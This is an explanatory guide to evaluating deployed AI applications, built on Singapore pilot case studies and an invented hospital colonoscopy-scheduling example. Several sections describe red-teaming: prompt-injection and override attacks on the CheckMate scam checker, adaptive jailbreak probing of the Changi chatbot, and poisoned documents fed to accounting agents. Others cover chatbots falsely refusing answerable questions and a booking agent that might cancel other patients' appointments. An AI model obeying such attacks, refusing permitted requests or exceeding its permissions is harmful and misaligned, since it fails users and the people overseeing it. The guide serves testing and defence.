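Free text is harder to measure than a date. One standard metric, "faithfulness", compares an application's output with its source document. The foundation warns that one version checks whether the source supports each statement in the output, while another checks only whether the source contradicts it. If the tool wrote that a patient had no family history of bowel cancer, and the report didn't mention family history, only the first version would count this as an error.

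IMDA adds that a metric should reflect which mistakes matter most to the organisation. Two common metrics, recall and precision, separate mistakes in reading a report that a single accuracy score would combine. Recall is the share of the growths in the report that the tool lists. It falls when the tool overlooks a growth, which can make the date too late. Precision is the share of the growths the tool lists that really are in the report. It falls when the tool counts one growth twice, which can make the date too early.

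### Where test data come from

Testers in Singapore's pilot used four kinds of data. Many used more than one, so the counts add up to more than 17.

| Test data | What it is | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Pilot applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented but plausible cases, often in large numbers | Failures in unusual situations and long conversations | Situations nobody thought to simulate | 10 |
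| Use-specific data | Past cases from the application's own job, or realistic copies | Everyday errors and how often they occur | Rare cases and attacks that the records don't contain | 9 |
| Red teaming | Deliberate attempts to make the application fail | Weaknesses that a determined person could exploit | How often ordinary users would run into them | 7 |
| Standard benchmark | A published set of prompts with fixed answers or marking criteria | Common problems, such as toxic content | Anything peculiar to the use | 5 |

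(The foundation's chart gives the last bar the wrong label, but benchmarks are the only one of the four kinds otherwise missing from it.)

Benchmarks are cheap and let a deployer compare its application with others. Pilot testers used them for general risks such as toxic content, data disclosure and security, but not to check answers drawn from a deployer's own documents, because no published benchmark contains the right answers. According to IMDA, the form of the questions also matters, so an application that handles medical documents needs a test made of realistic clinical notes rather than multiple-choice questions about medicine.

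The hospital's 1,200 reports are use-specific data and will form the core of its test. They show how the tool handles ordinary work but may not include some awkward cases. The specialists therefore write another 100 reports in which, for example, a doctor mentions one growth twice, gives a size in centimetres instead of millimetres, or uses an unfamiliar abbreviation. Similarly, in the pilot, Resaro took 100 ordinary queries for Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values and numerical and logical errors.

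The firm also spends a day on red teaming. Based on the register, its testers imitate somebody who wants later dates so that the waiting list gets shorter. They check whether adding text to a report can change the date when the medical findings stay the same. IMDA advises combining people who know the field, people who know AI and people who resemble the users, so the hospital lends the firm a clinician and a booking clerk.

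The firm reports the three sets of results separately because it can estimate how often the tool will fail in normal use only from the random sample of past reports.

### Simulated travellers at Changi Airport

The airport's public chatbot, AskMax, answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. Two firms tested it in the pilot, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes both tests.

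Guardrails AI tested for invented answers, toxic language and false refusals, which occur when a chatbot declines a question it should answer. The test for false refusals is needed because a chatbot that refused every question would pass the other two. Guardrails AI measured the false refusal rate as the share of refused requests that were within the chatbot's job and covered by its documents. If a chatbot refused 50 of 1,000 requests, and 20 of those 50 were questions about the airport that its documents covered, its false refusal rate would be 40%. Those 20 refusals are only 2% of all requests, so a reader needs to know which denominator a rate uses.

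Guardrails AI and the airport's business staff defined a set of typical users, or personas. People then thought up situations for these travellers, and a language model turned the situations into large numbers of questions. For each topic, Guardrails AI ran about 100 simulated conversations of several exchanges each on a copy of the chatbot with a snapshot of its documents.

The team changed its priorities halfway through, after it saw recurring patterns in the first conversations. This is a sensible way to explore an unfamiliar application. But a tester who has promised fixed pass marks should finish exploring first, then run the measured test on new cases.

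The method can also miss some failures, because Guardrails AI based its questions on the airport's documents and checked the answers against the same documents. If a document gave an airline's old terminal, the chatbot could repeat the mistake and pass. The tests might leave out questions that travellers ask but no document covers. The airport could reduce both problems by having staff check the documents and by adding questions from real travellers.

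PRISM Eval, the second firm, tried to provoke harmful answers in six areas, including hate and illegal activities. Its software sent about 27,000 prompts and adjusted them according to the replies. A language model graded each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a grade of 3 or higher counted as a failure.

The test measured the average number of steps it took to get such an answer, but the airport had no accepted standard for how many steps are enough. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with plain language models, though imperfectly, because AskMax also has filters and its own documents. AIDX had the same problem when it tested a public chatbot from Fourtitude. The share of attacks that succeed is hard to interpret without a baseline, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025). A deployer could create a baseline by running the same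 attacks on the previous version of its system.

An upgrade to PRISM Eval's platform during the pilot made its earlier scripts incompatible, and the team had to adjust them to finish. The hospital's testing agreement fixes the version of the colonoscopy tool, but it should also fix the version of the tester's software, because a change in that software could change the score even if the tool stayed the same.

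### Attacks on CheckMate's scam checker

CheckMate is a volunteer-run service to which people forward suspicious messages on WhatsApp. An AI agent searches the web, visits pages and scans links, then drafts a verdict. Most of the service's users are honest, but scammers have a reason to fool it. The British firm Advai therefore focused its tests on attacks meant to make the service approve a harmful message, produce harmful content or stop responding.

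The AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) describes three stages of testing. Advai began with 300 samples from PINT and 100 from BIPIA, two public collections of attempts to override an application's instructions, and added 50 prompts of its own. Its experts then wrote 386 prompts specifically for CheckMate, covering text, images and images with captions. Finally, a language model generated 380 variations on the experts' prompts, which Advai ran as 1,112 queries to see how often the failures recurred. Each query's label recorded its purpose, run and repeat, so the team could tell new failures from repeated ones.

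The public samples gave a useful first impression but were a weak indicator of how well the service would resist attack. They test how a general model handles hostile instructions, while CheckMate accepts only certain inputs and reviews them before and after the model runs. A successful scam also has to fool both the agent and the person who received the message, and changes that mislead the agent may make the message look odd to that person.

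The custom work took a lot of time. Advai spent 115 hours on human evaluation, compared with 16 hours building the system that generated variations and six connecting its software to the service.

Advai found that CheckMate resisted a variety of attacks, and attributed much of this to the design of the service rather than the choice of model. This is plausible, but the case study doesn't report the obvious check of running the same attacks with a different model or without the review steps.

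### Testing the parts as well as the output

That check would be a form of component testing, which examines the parts inside an application, whereas output testing judges only what the application produces. IMDA describes component testing as either testing a part on its own or removing it to see how the whole application changes.

The pilot's clearest example is the report summariser at Changi General Hospital. A fine-tuned Claude model reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on any tissue removed. It extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of growths, and recommends follow-up according to an American guideline. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a popular open-source metric and wanted to know whether it could rely on automated scores without a person reviewing every case.

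The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe split the job into two parts, extracting facts and applying the guideline. SoftServe wrote the guideline's decision tree as rules in Python, then compared the application's results in several ways.

| What SoftServe compared | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|
| The application's recommendation with the specialists' recommendation | The patient would get the wrong advice |
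| The extracted facts with the specialists' facts | The model misread the reports |
| The application's recommendation with the one the coded rules give for the same extracted facts | The application misapplied the guideline |
| The extracted facts with each other, such as no growths but a size for the largest | The model made an error, whatever the reports say |

The last two comparisons don't need specialists' answers, so a hospital could run them on thousands of reports at little cost.

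SoftServe found that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after extracting the facts wrongly. This can happen when several facts lead to the same advice. Suppose that, under a guideline, patients should return in three years if they had at least five growths or any growth of 10 millimetres or more. A patient with six growths, one of them 12 millimetres across, gets the right date even if the application misses the size of the largest. If the patient had only two growths, including the large one, the same mistake would delay the next examination.

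The test itself had weaknesses. The coded rules left out some unusual cases, so a mismatch could be the tester's fault. The team planned to check the specialists' answers for contradictions but didn't during the pilot. The hospital also changed the application's instructions slightly so that it would list the eight facts in a fixed format, so SoftServe tested a slightly different version from the one clinicians had been using.

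SoftServe also thought that extracting one fact at a time was significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once, as the application did. This suggestion is useful to a designer, but the test could hardly have shown that extracting one fact at a time was worse, because it used the facts extracted that way as the standard for comparison.

The work took about 30 hours and used roughly 100 reports. According to the case study, that is too few to capture how much the documents vary. The results are confidential.

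The invented hospital can make the same comparisons because its agreement requires the vendor to supply the findings and the rule behind every date. Suppose the outside firm runs a trial on 100 old reports before the main test and gets these results.

| | Right date | Wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Findings correct | 90 | 1 |
| Findings wrong | 6 | 3 |

An output test would show 96% accuracy and four wrong dates. The component test shows nine misread reports, six of which happened not to affect the date. It also shows that one wrong date came from the coded guideline, which the vendor can correct for every similar patient at once. The other three came from the language model and will probably be harder to fix.

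The pass marks still apply to the dates, because those are what patients receive. The vendor can use the findings to decide what to repair, and the firm can use them to decide which kinds of report to add to its awkward cases. The AI Verify Foundation notes that looking inside an application takes more effort and best suits high-stakes uses.

### Measuring bias between groups

An application can be accurate on average and still treat some groups worse. A common metric for tools that select people is the impact ratio from New York City's hiring law. It is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a hiring tool selects 30% of women and 45% of men, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 45, or 0.67. This is below the 0.8 rule of thumb, so the employer should investigate.

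The ratio can be very uncertain in a small test. If the tool had assessed 100 women and 100 men, the 95% interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.96, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. With 1,000 in each group, the interval would be about 0.59 to 0.75.

The impact ratio also does not measure whether the tool chose qualified people. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates in one group are qualified and the tool selects 30 of them, while in another group 60 of 100 are qualified and it selects 45. The impact ratio is again 0.67, but the tool selected 75% of the qualified candidates in each group. IMDA lists this second comparison, true positive rate parity, among the alternatives. It requires a reliable record of who was qualified, which past hiring decisions may not provide if they were biased.

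A tester without such a record can change one characteristic and see whether the result changes. The testing firm Asenion did this for Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company whose tool scores job interviews, by creating candidates with identical answers but different genders and races. Any difference in their scores had to come from the demographic details or from randomness in the tool. IMDA recommends also varying indirect clues, such as a career break to care for children, because a tool may react to those even when nobody states a candidate's gender.

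Asenion later tested a recruitment product from impress.ai in Singapore's sandbox. *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* reports that Asenion calculated impact ratios by race, by gender and by the two combined. The combined ratios matter because a tool could select the same share of women as men, and the same share of every racial group, while rarely selecting women from one of those groups.

Asenion drew the CVs from a library of 50,000 that it had generated, and made another set that matched the composition of Singapore's population. Generated CVs make up for a shortage of real ones, but the results depend on how the generator distributes skills and experience. If every group receives equally strong CVs, the ratio shows how the tool treats equal candidates, but it doesn't predict how many people from each group an employer will interview.

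The colonoscopy tool doesn't select anyone, so the hospital compares error rates instead. Late dates should be too rare for a useful comparison between men and women. Misread findings are more common, so comparing those is more likely to reveal any difference.

### People, rules and language models as graders

Finally, testers choose who or what marks the outputs. Of the pilot's 17 applications, 13 or 14 were tested with human reviewers, about as many with language models, and nine or ten with fixed rules. The counts are inexact because the foundation's table and text differ by one.

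Grading by fixed rules costs little and always gives the same answer the same mark, but it works only where the right answer is objective. Once the specialists have worked out the correct dates, a few lines of code can calculate how far off the tool's dates are, and using a language model instead would only add errors.

A language model can judge things that rules can't, such as whether a summary is complete or a reply might offend a religious group. It is also faster than a person and doesn't get tired. Guardrails AI used a different grader for each risk in the airport's chatbot. The first split each answer into claims and looked for support for them in the airport's documents. The second was a public model for detecting toxic language, and the third was a classifier that recognised false refusals from examples.

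Model graders are biased by features unrelated to an answer's quality, and these biases have changed as models have improved. The best known is position bias, where the order of two answers affects which one wins. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that this bias had almost disappeared from 2026 models. But wordiness still biased all five 2026 language models in the study, and emotional tone and appeals to authority could also sway their verdicts.

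The effect of answer length on a grader depends on the model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the longer answer was also more complete, all five models chose it at least 88% of the time. A tester therefore can't apply a standard correction for length and has to check each grader used.

Graders may also favour answers from their own model or related models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models gave their own answers higher scores when grading tasks that combine images and text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses evidence of favouritism within model families even when graders follow a marking scheme, but notes that in a simple comparison, better answers can look like favouritism. The consultancy PwC says it hasn't observed the problem in its own assessments of applications. Choosing a grader made by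 a different company from the model being tested is still an easy precaution.

Adding a second grader helps less than it might seem, because two graders that agree may have made the same mistake. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch on Jev, a specialised grading model. On the errors Jev was most confident about, language models gave the same wrong answer about 96% of the time.

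The tester can fix this by calibrating the grader against experts, who mark a sample of outputs without seeing the grader's marks. The tester then adjusts the grader's instructions until its marks agree well enough with the experts'. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of this for the airport, and its reviewers then checked a sample from every topic. The final comparison should use new outputs, because the tester has tuned the instructions to suit the old ones.

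In the impress.ai test, people could overrule the grader when they thought it was wrong. This makes the results more accurate only if they review passes as well as failures, because every correction to a failure raises the score.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a grader when failures are rare. If 4% of the dates are wrong, a grader that approves everything agrees with the experts 96% of the time. More useful measures are the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its specificity (the share of acceptable outputs it passes).

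Suppose the hospital wants to check the tool on 10,000 more past reports. Specialists would need 500 hours to read them, so the firm uses a language model as a grader, which reads each report and flags any date that looks wrong. The grader flags 6%. In calibration, its sensitivity was 0.80 and its specificity was 0.97.

The flagged dates are a mixture of real failures and false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 to separate them. They apply it to accuracy, but it works equally well for failures:

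true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or 3.9%, so about 390 of the 10,000 dates are wrong. The grader catches 312 of them and wrongly flags 288 of the other 9,610, for a total of 600 flags.

If the specificity were 0.95, the estimated failure rate would drop to 0.01 ÷ 0.75, or 1.3%, because more than four in five flags would be false alarms. A difference of two percentage points in specificity changes the estimate by a factor of three.

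The hospital therefore needs to measure the grader's specificity precisely. Suppose it calibrated the grader on 200 correct dates and 50 wrong ones, and the grader wrongly flagged six of the correct dates and caught 40 of the wrong ones. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which allows for uncertainty in both the calibration and the test, would run from almost zero to 6.7%. Grading another 100,000 reports would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from calibrating on only 200 correct dates.

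With 2,000 correct dates in the calibration and the same error rates, the interval would be about 2.7% to 5.3%. Specialists could instead read 2,050 reports chosen at random and count the wrong dates. If they found 3.9%, the interval would be 3.1% to 4.8%, which is narrower and doesn't depend on a grader. Lee and colleagues find that automated grading gives a more reliable estimate than human grading only under certain conditions. For rare failures like these, the hospital gets more from the grader by using it to find suspicious dates for specialists to examine.

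The correction can also fail when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small, because dividing by it then magnifies every error in the calibration (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). The denominator is 0.77 in the hospital's example and would be zero for a grader that guessed.

Using one calibration for two models is even riskier. Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions. For one grader, the denominator was 0.38 with one model's answers and only 0.09 with the other's. Using the same calibration for both could make the less accurate model look clearly better. In simulations, such comparisons were sometimes less accurate with the correction than without it. If the vendor updates the colonoscopy tool, the firm should recalibrate the grader on the new version's dates before deciding which version is better. The two sites may also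 need separate calibrations, since the grader could make more mistakes with dictated reports.

A tester who needs only a pass or a fail can build the uncertainty into the decision rule. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a statistical test that keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a system below a chosen limit, such as 5%, even when the tester has only an estimate of the grader's accuracy. A worse grader requires a larger sample but does not raise the risk of a false pass.

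None of these methods makes the grader suitable for the hospital's hard gate on late dates. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 misses one failure in five, so a clean result from it wouldn't show that the tool had made no serious errors. The specialists still have to read all 1,200 reports in the main test.

### When the application takes actions

Suppose the vendor also offers an agent that, as well as recommending a date, looks up the patient's record, finds a free appointment, books it and sends the letter. A correct date is no longer enough to pass the test, because the agent could cause harm while carrying out these steps.

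The first additional test checks the agent's permissions. The agent only needs to read one patient's record and create one appointment. The firm should give it tasks that might lead it to do more, such as finding a slot in a fully booked week, when it could make room by cancelling someone else's examination. The booking system itself should block the cancellation, since a language model may not follow an instruction to leave other appointments alone. IMDA mentions filters that check whether an agent's actions are safe and valid before they take effect, and the firm can test those separately.

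Intermediate steps need checking as well. An agent might open the wrong patient's record, correct itself and then book the right appointment. The final result would look correct, but the agent would have breached someone's privacy. The firm can detect this only if the agent logs every record it opens and every action it takes. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of five steps right, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly only about 95% of the time.

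To find side effects, the firm compares the booking system before and after each task. There should be one new appointment, one letter and no other change. The firm should also interrupt the agent halfway through a task, because a restart could produce two bookings, or a letter for an appointment that doesn't exist. These tests require a copy of the booking system that the firm can restore to its original state after every test.

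Singapore's testers are beginning to deal with these problems. Three of the pilot's applications used a model to direct an agent's work. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 further case studies from 2026, including impress.ai's hiring agent and Earlybird's accounting agents.

Earlybird's agents read invoices and receipts, write entries in a company's accounts and match them to bank payments. They also remember earlier transactions. When an agent recognises a pattern, it reuses the previous treatment without analysing the item again. This saves time, but a mistake in the memory could affect every similar payment afterwards, and a tester who cleared the memory between cases would miss that effect.

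*Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* describes how Knovel Engineering tested the agents on separate documents and on sequences in which earlier transactions could influence later ones. Knovel blurred and rotated some documents to imitate poor phone photographs, and manipulated others to see whether they could corrupt later work. The agents contained the isolated attacks, and the bad documents didn't affect what followed. The case study gives less detail about further tests of the agents' memory and reports only that they highlighted the importance of human oversight and layers of checks.

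Knovel concluded that the agents were reliable under realistic conditions, but it tested them on only about 100 documents, and the case study gives no error rates. Even if the agents had handled every document correctly, their true failure rate could have been as high as about 3%. The work took Knovel 25 days and Earlybird three days.

The impress.ai agent interviews job candidates by chat, without a human interviewer. It chooses each question based on what the candidate has already said, so Asenion couldn't test its replies one at a time. Asenion also had trouble restarting conversations from the same point. The developer had built the agent without a testing interface, so the two companies had to write custom software to run the tests. Together they spent about 220 hours on the whole project, including the bias tests.

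In Asenion's tests, a single successful attack was enough to fail a category of risk, and testing of that category stopped there. If no attack succeeded, Asenion continued until it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was no more than 1%. Stopping early saves money when one failure is enough to block release. But it leaves the developer with a single example, and a repair that prevents that attack may not prevent similar ones. A tester could make a fixed number of further attempts after the first failure to give the developer more examples.

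The hospital declines the vendor's booking agent for now. It has no copy of its booking system where mistakes made during testing would do no harm, and the version of the agent that only recommends dates has not yet passed its tests.

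## Trials in real use, the assurance report and the decision to release

The colonoscopy tool failed its first attempt at the main test. It gave one patient from the smaller clinic a date two years too late, because the doctor had dictated a growth only in the report's closing remarks. The vendor fixed the fault, and the outside firm tested the new version on 1,200 new reports. No date at either site was more than a year late, and the tool also met the pass mark for early dates. But the test judged the tool's dates before any clinician saw them, and patients will receive whatever date the clinician signs.

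### What happens when people use the output

An accurate tool can do little to help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong with patients in ten written scenarios. When three language models were given the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group who used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

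In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but users often left it out of their final answers. Tests with medical exam questions and simulated users did not predict these failures. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but finding out would require another test with real users.

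Doctors benefit more from such advice, though it can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

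The sources made a large difference when the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the sources supported the assistant's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source did support it kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing but misleading sources may have been harder. Even so, the hospital should be careful about displaying a sentence from the report beside each date. If the tool overlooked a growth, the sentence could be accurate and still give the clinician no reason to read further.

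Clinicians can also ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied a tool that warns clinicians in Kenya about possible mistakes. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated the advice in 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

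The hospital therefore tests its clinicians together with the tool. It uses the vendor's test copy to show them 600 reports with recommended dates, 60 of which are deliberately years too late. At 36 seconds a report, the time the hospital has set aside, they catch 18 of the 60, or 30% (95% interval about 20% to 43%). With three minutes a report, they catch 51. They may do worse in ordinary work, where nobody has warned them about planted errors and wrong dates are much rarer.

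### Silent runs, pilots and randomised trials

The hospital can try the tool on current patients in three ways, which differ in cost and in what the hospital can learn from them. In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the tool processes real cases as they arrive, but the people treating the patients don't see its output.

A silent run at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children exposed a fault that earlier testing had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 in the silent run, no better than guessing, because the model classed every kidney as obstructed.

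The team first suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for this barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the model had been trained on JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the area to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent run. The fault affected no one's treatment because the clinicians had never seen the predictions.

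A silent trial can take a long time when there are few cases. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports one at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital that took six months to cover 1,052 admissions. Calling an evaluation a silent trial also guarantees little about its quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 published evaluations and found no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all the evaluations reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the output against what was actually wrong with the patients.

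The invented hospital runs its tool silently for four weeks, on 4,000 reports. The tool and the doctors disagree by more than a year on 350. Specialists read all of these, along with 200 of the reports where the two agreed, in case both had made the same mistake. They find no misread report that led to a late date. But 36 patients needed an earlier examination because of a laboratory result that arrived later. The doctors had waited for the result before choosing a date, while the tool had produced a date within minutes. The main test couldn't have revealed this, because the specialists had worked out the correct dates from the colonoscopy reports alone.

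In a limited pilot, a few people use the tool for real decisions under close supervision. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists what this can measure, including how often staff accept, edit or override the output and how the tool affects their workload. Two clinicians at the hospital use the tool for 800 reports, and a specialist checks every date before the letter goes out. The clinicians change 30 dates. The specialist agrees with 18 of the changes, but the other 12 replaced a correct date with a wrong one.

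The hospital would need a randomised trial to show that the tool caused an improvement, because the clinicians who volunteer for a pilot may be unusually careful. In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases get the tool. Suppose the tool would cut late dates from 15 in every 1,000 reports to five. A trial would need about 1,550 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is little more than three weeks' work for this hospital. If the hospital assigned clinicians to the groups instead of reports, it would need more reports, because one clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other. The Kenyan researchers assigned clinicians anyway, because a clinician could hardly keep switching between working with and without the tool.

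Effects on health are much harder to detect. Suppose three in every 1,000 patients developed cancer before their next examination, and the tool reduced this to 2.5. A trial would need about 172,000 patients in each group, which is more than six years of the hospital's reports. It would then need to follow the patients for years.

| Design | The hospital's version | What it can show | What it can't show | Specialists' time |
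|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The tool processes 4,000 reports while doctors work as before | Whether the tool copes with current reports and live systems | How clinicians respond to its dates | 27.5 hours |
| Limited pilot | Two clinicians use the tool for 800 reports | How staff use the tool and what they change | Whether the tool caused an improvement | 40 hours |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which of 3,100 reports get a date from the tool | Whether the tool leads to fewer late dates | Effects on cancer, unless the trial is far larger | 155 hours |

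Better decisions don't always produce a measurable benefit for patients. In the Kenyan trial of 9,691 patients, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't establish whether the tool helped patients. The medical reference service epocrates reports that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit in such a setting.

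Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials, and only three had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

### The Swedish mammography trial

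*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI. The trial has the strongest design of any study described here. In the group screened without AI, two radiologists read every woman's images, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, the AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. An interim analysis had found that this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

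Screening with AI found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), while screening without it found 262 of 355 (73.8%). The totals of 420 and 355 include interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening was due, or within two years. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without (93 cancers). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI-supported screening as "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result met that criterion. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast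 cancers* (2026) overstates the result by reporting that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

The results, including the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%, don't show whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and catching them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help to tell the two groups apart.

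For another hospital, the trial is good evidence that radiologists working with AI can find more cancers with less reading and no more false alarms, but it doesn't show that they will do so everywhere. All four sites were in Sweden and used the same AI system and type of mammography machine. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers had no data on ethnicity. A hospital where one radiologist reads each image would also be comparing AI-supported reading with a different baseline. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging this trial's results with those of two other prospective studies, from Sweden and Korea, because the three addressed different questions.

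The software has changed too. The trial used version 1.7. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, that version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The new version may be an improvement, but it may also change a hospital's workload, because in the trial the highest score sent a woman's images to a second radiologist. A hospital should therefore first test the new version on images from its own machines, without using the scores in patients' care.

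The trial did not measure how well software reads colonoscopy reports. The hospital would learn more about that from *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis* (Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues, 2026), which validated a real tool at two centres. The tool analyses colonoscopy and tissue reports to support follow-up decisions.

### Building the assurance case

By now the hospital has results from several tests, and some of them conflict. An assurance case organises them into a written argument that other people can check. It states a claim, the context in which the claim should hold, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. It also lists objections that could defeat the claim, called defeaters. In one British evaluation of software that reads chest X-rays, results from shadow mode went into the safety case, which is one kind of assurance case,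 according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

The hospital's main claim is that using the tool will lead to fewer late dates than working them out by hand, without many more early ones. The claim applies to the tested version of the tool at the hospital's two sites, except in the cases that the use description excludes. The argument has four steps.

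| Step in the argument | Evidence | Objection that could defeat it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rarely gives late dates | No late dates in 600 reports from each site | The tool passed on its second attempt, and a bad tool can pass by luck | Accepted, with both attempts on record |
| The dates take account of laboratory results | None | The silent run found 36 patients whose results called for an earlier date | Defeated until the workflow changes |
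| Clinicians catch the tool's mistakes | Clinicians caught 18 of 60 planted errors | They missed the other 42 | Defeated at 36 seconds a report |
| Patients understand the letter | Twenty patients read a draft and explained it correctly | They may still not come in three years' time | Open until patients' appointments fall due |

If the vendor's repair had fixed nothing and the tool still gave late dates for 0.5% of one site's reports, it would have had nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two 600-report tests at that site by luck. The hospital accepts this risk because the silent run also found no late dates caused by misread reports.

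The third step fails, so the hospital removes it and checks whether the main claim still holds. It does, because the pass mark for late dates never relied on the clinicians. If the hospital had written only "a clinician reviews every date" in its summary, the manager might have assumed there was a second safeguard.

People who have spent months on a project find it hard to think of reasons to stop it. The hospital therefore asks a doctor from another department to write the objections before the project team drafts its answers.

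### Grading the system as a whole

Kim and colleagues offer outside assessors a method for grading a whole system, including the way the team built and introduced it.

The assessor first finds named people for each of six roles, from leaders to affected communities. A responsibility matrix sets out how involved each group should be at each stage, from proposing the system to monitoring it. The assessor then interviews these people, mainly to learn how the team worked, and collects data, code, models and records to see what the work produced.

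A second table, the maturity matrix, covers 41 topics. For each one, the assessor rates the process and the outcome as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. For example, a team that has never considered what to do if its model causes harm is Lagging. To be Industry-Leading, the team needs a plan that covers enough different situations and includes switching the model off.

The ratings determine one of four grades for each stage and for the whole system.

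| Grade | Meaning | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate access to perform the evaluation | The assessor can't rate one or more topics |
| 2 | Below baseline expectations | At least one topic is Lagging |
| 3 | Meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice | The lowest rating is Basic |
| 4 | Meets best practice | Every topic is Intermediate or better |

The lowest grade means that the assessor can't give an opinion, so it doesn't show whether the system is bad or nearly good enough. This rule is useful because an owner can't improve its grade by hiding a weak area. But the weakest topic determines the overall grade. If the colonoscopy vendor shared all its records except those about its training data, the tool would get the same grade as if the vendor had refused to share anything. Poor record-keeping would lower the grade as much as having no plan for harm. The hospital's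 manager should therefore read the individual ratings, and would still need the test results, because none of the grades depends on a pass mark for late dates.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on the document-tagging tool and the housing-assistance system described earlier, holding four interviews about the tagging tool and seven about the housing system. At the private firm, leaders had pushed for the tagging tool despite scant evidence that it was technically feasible. At the public agency, three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and knowledge had been lost as one replaced another. One user of the housing system wanted to know how the model affected people later in the process, but had no way to find out.

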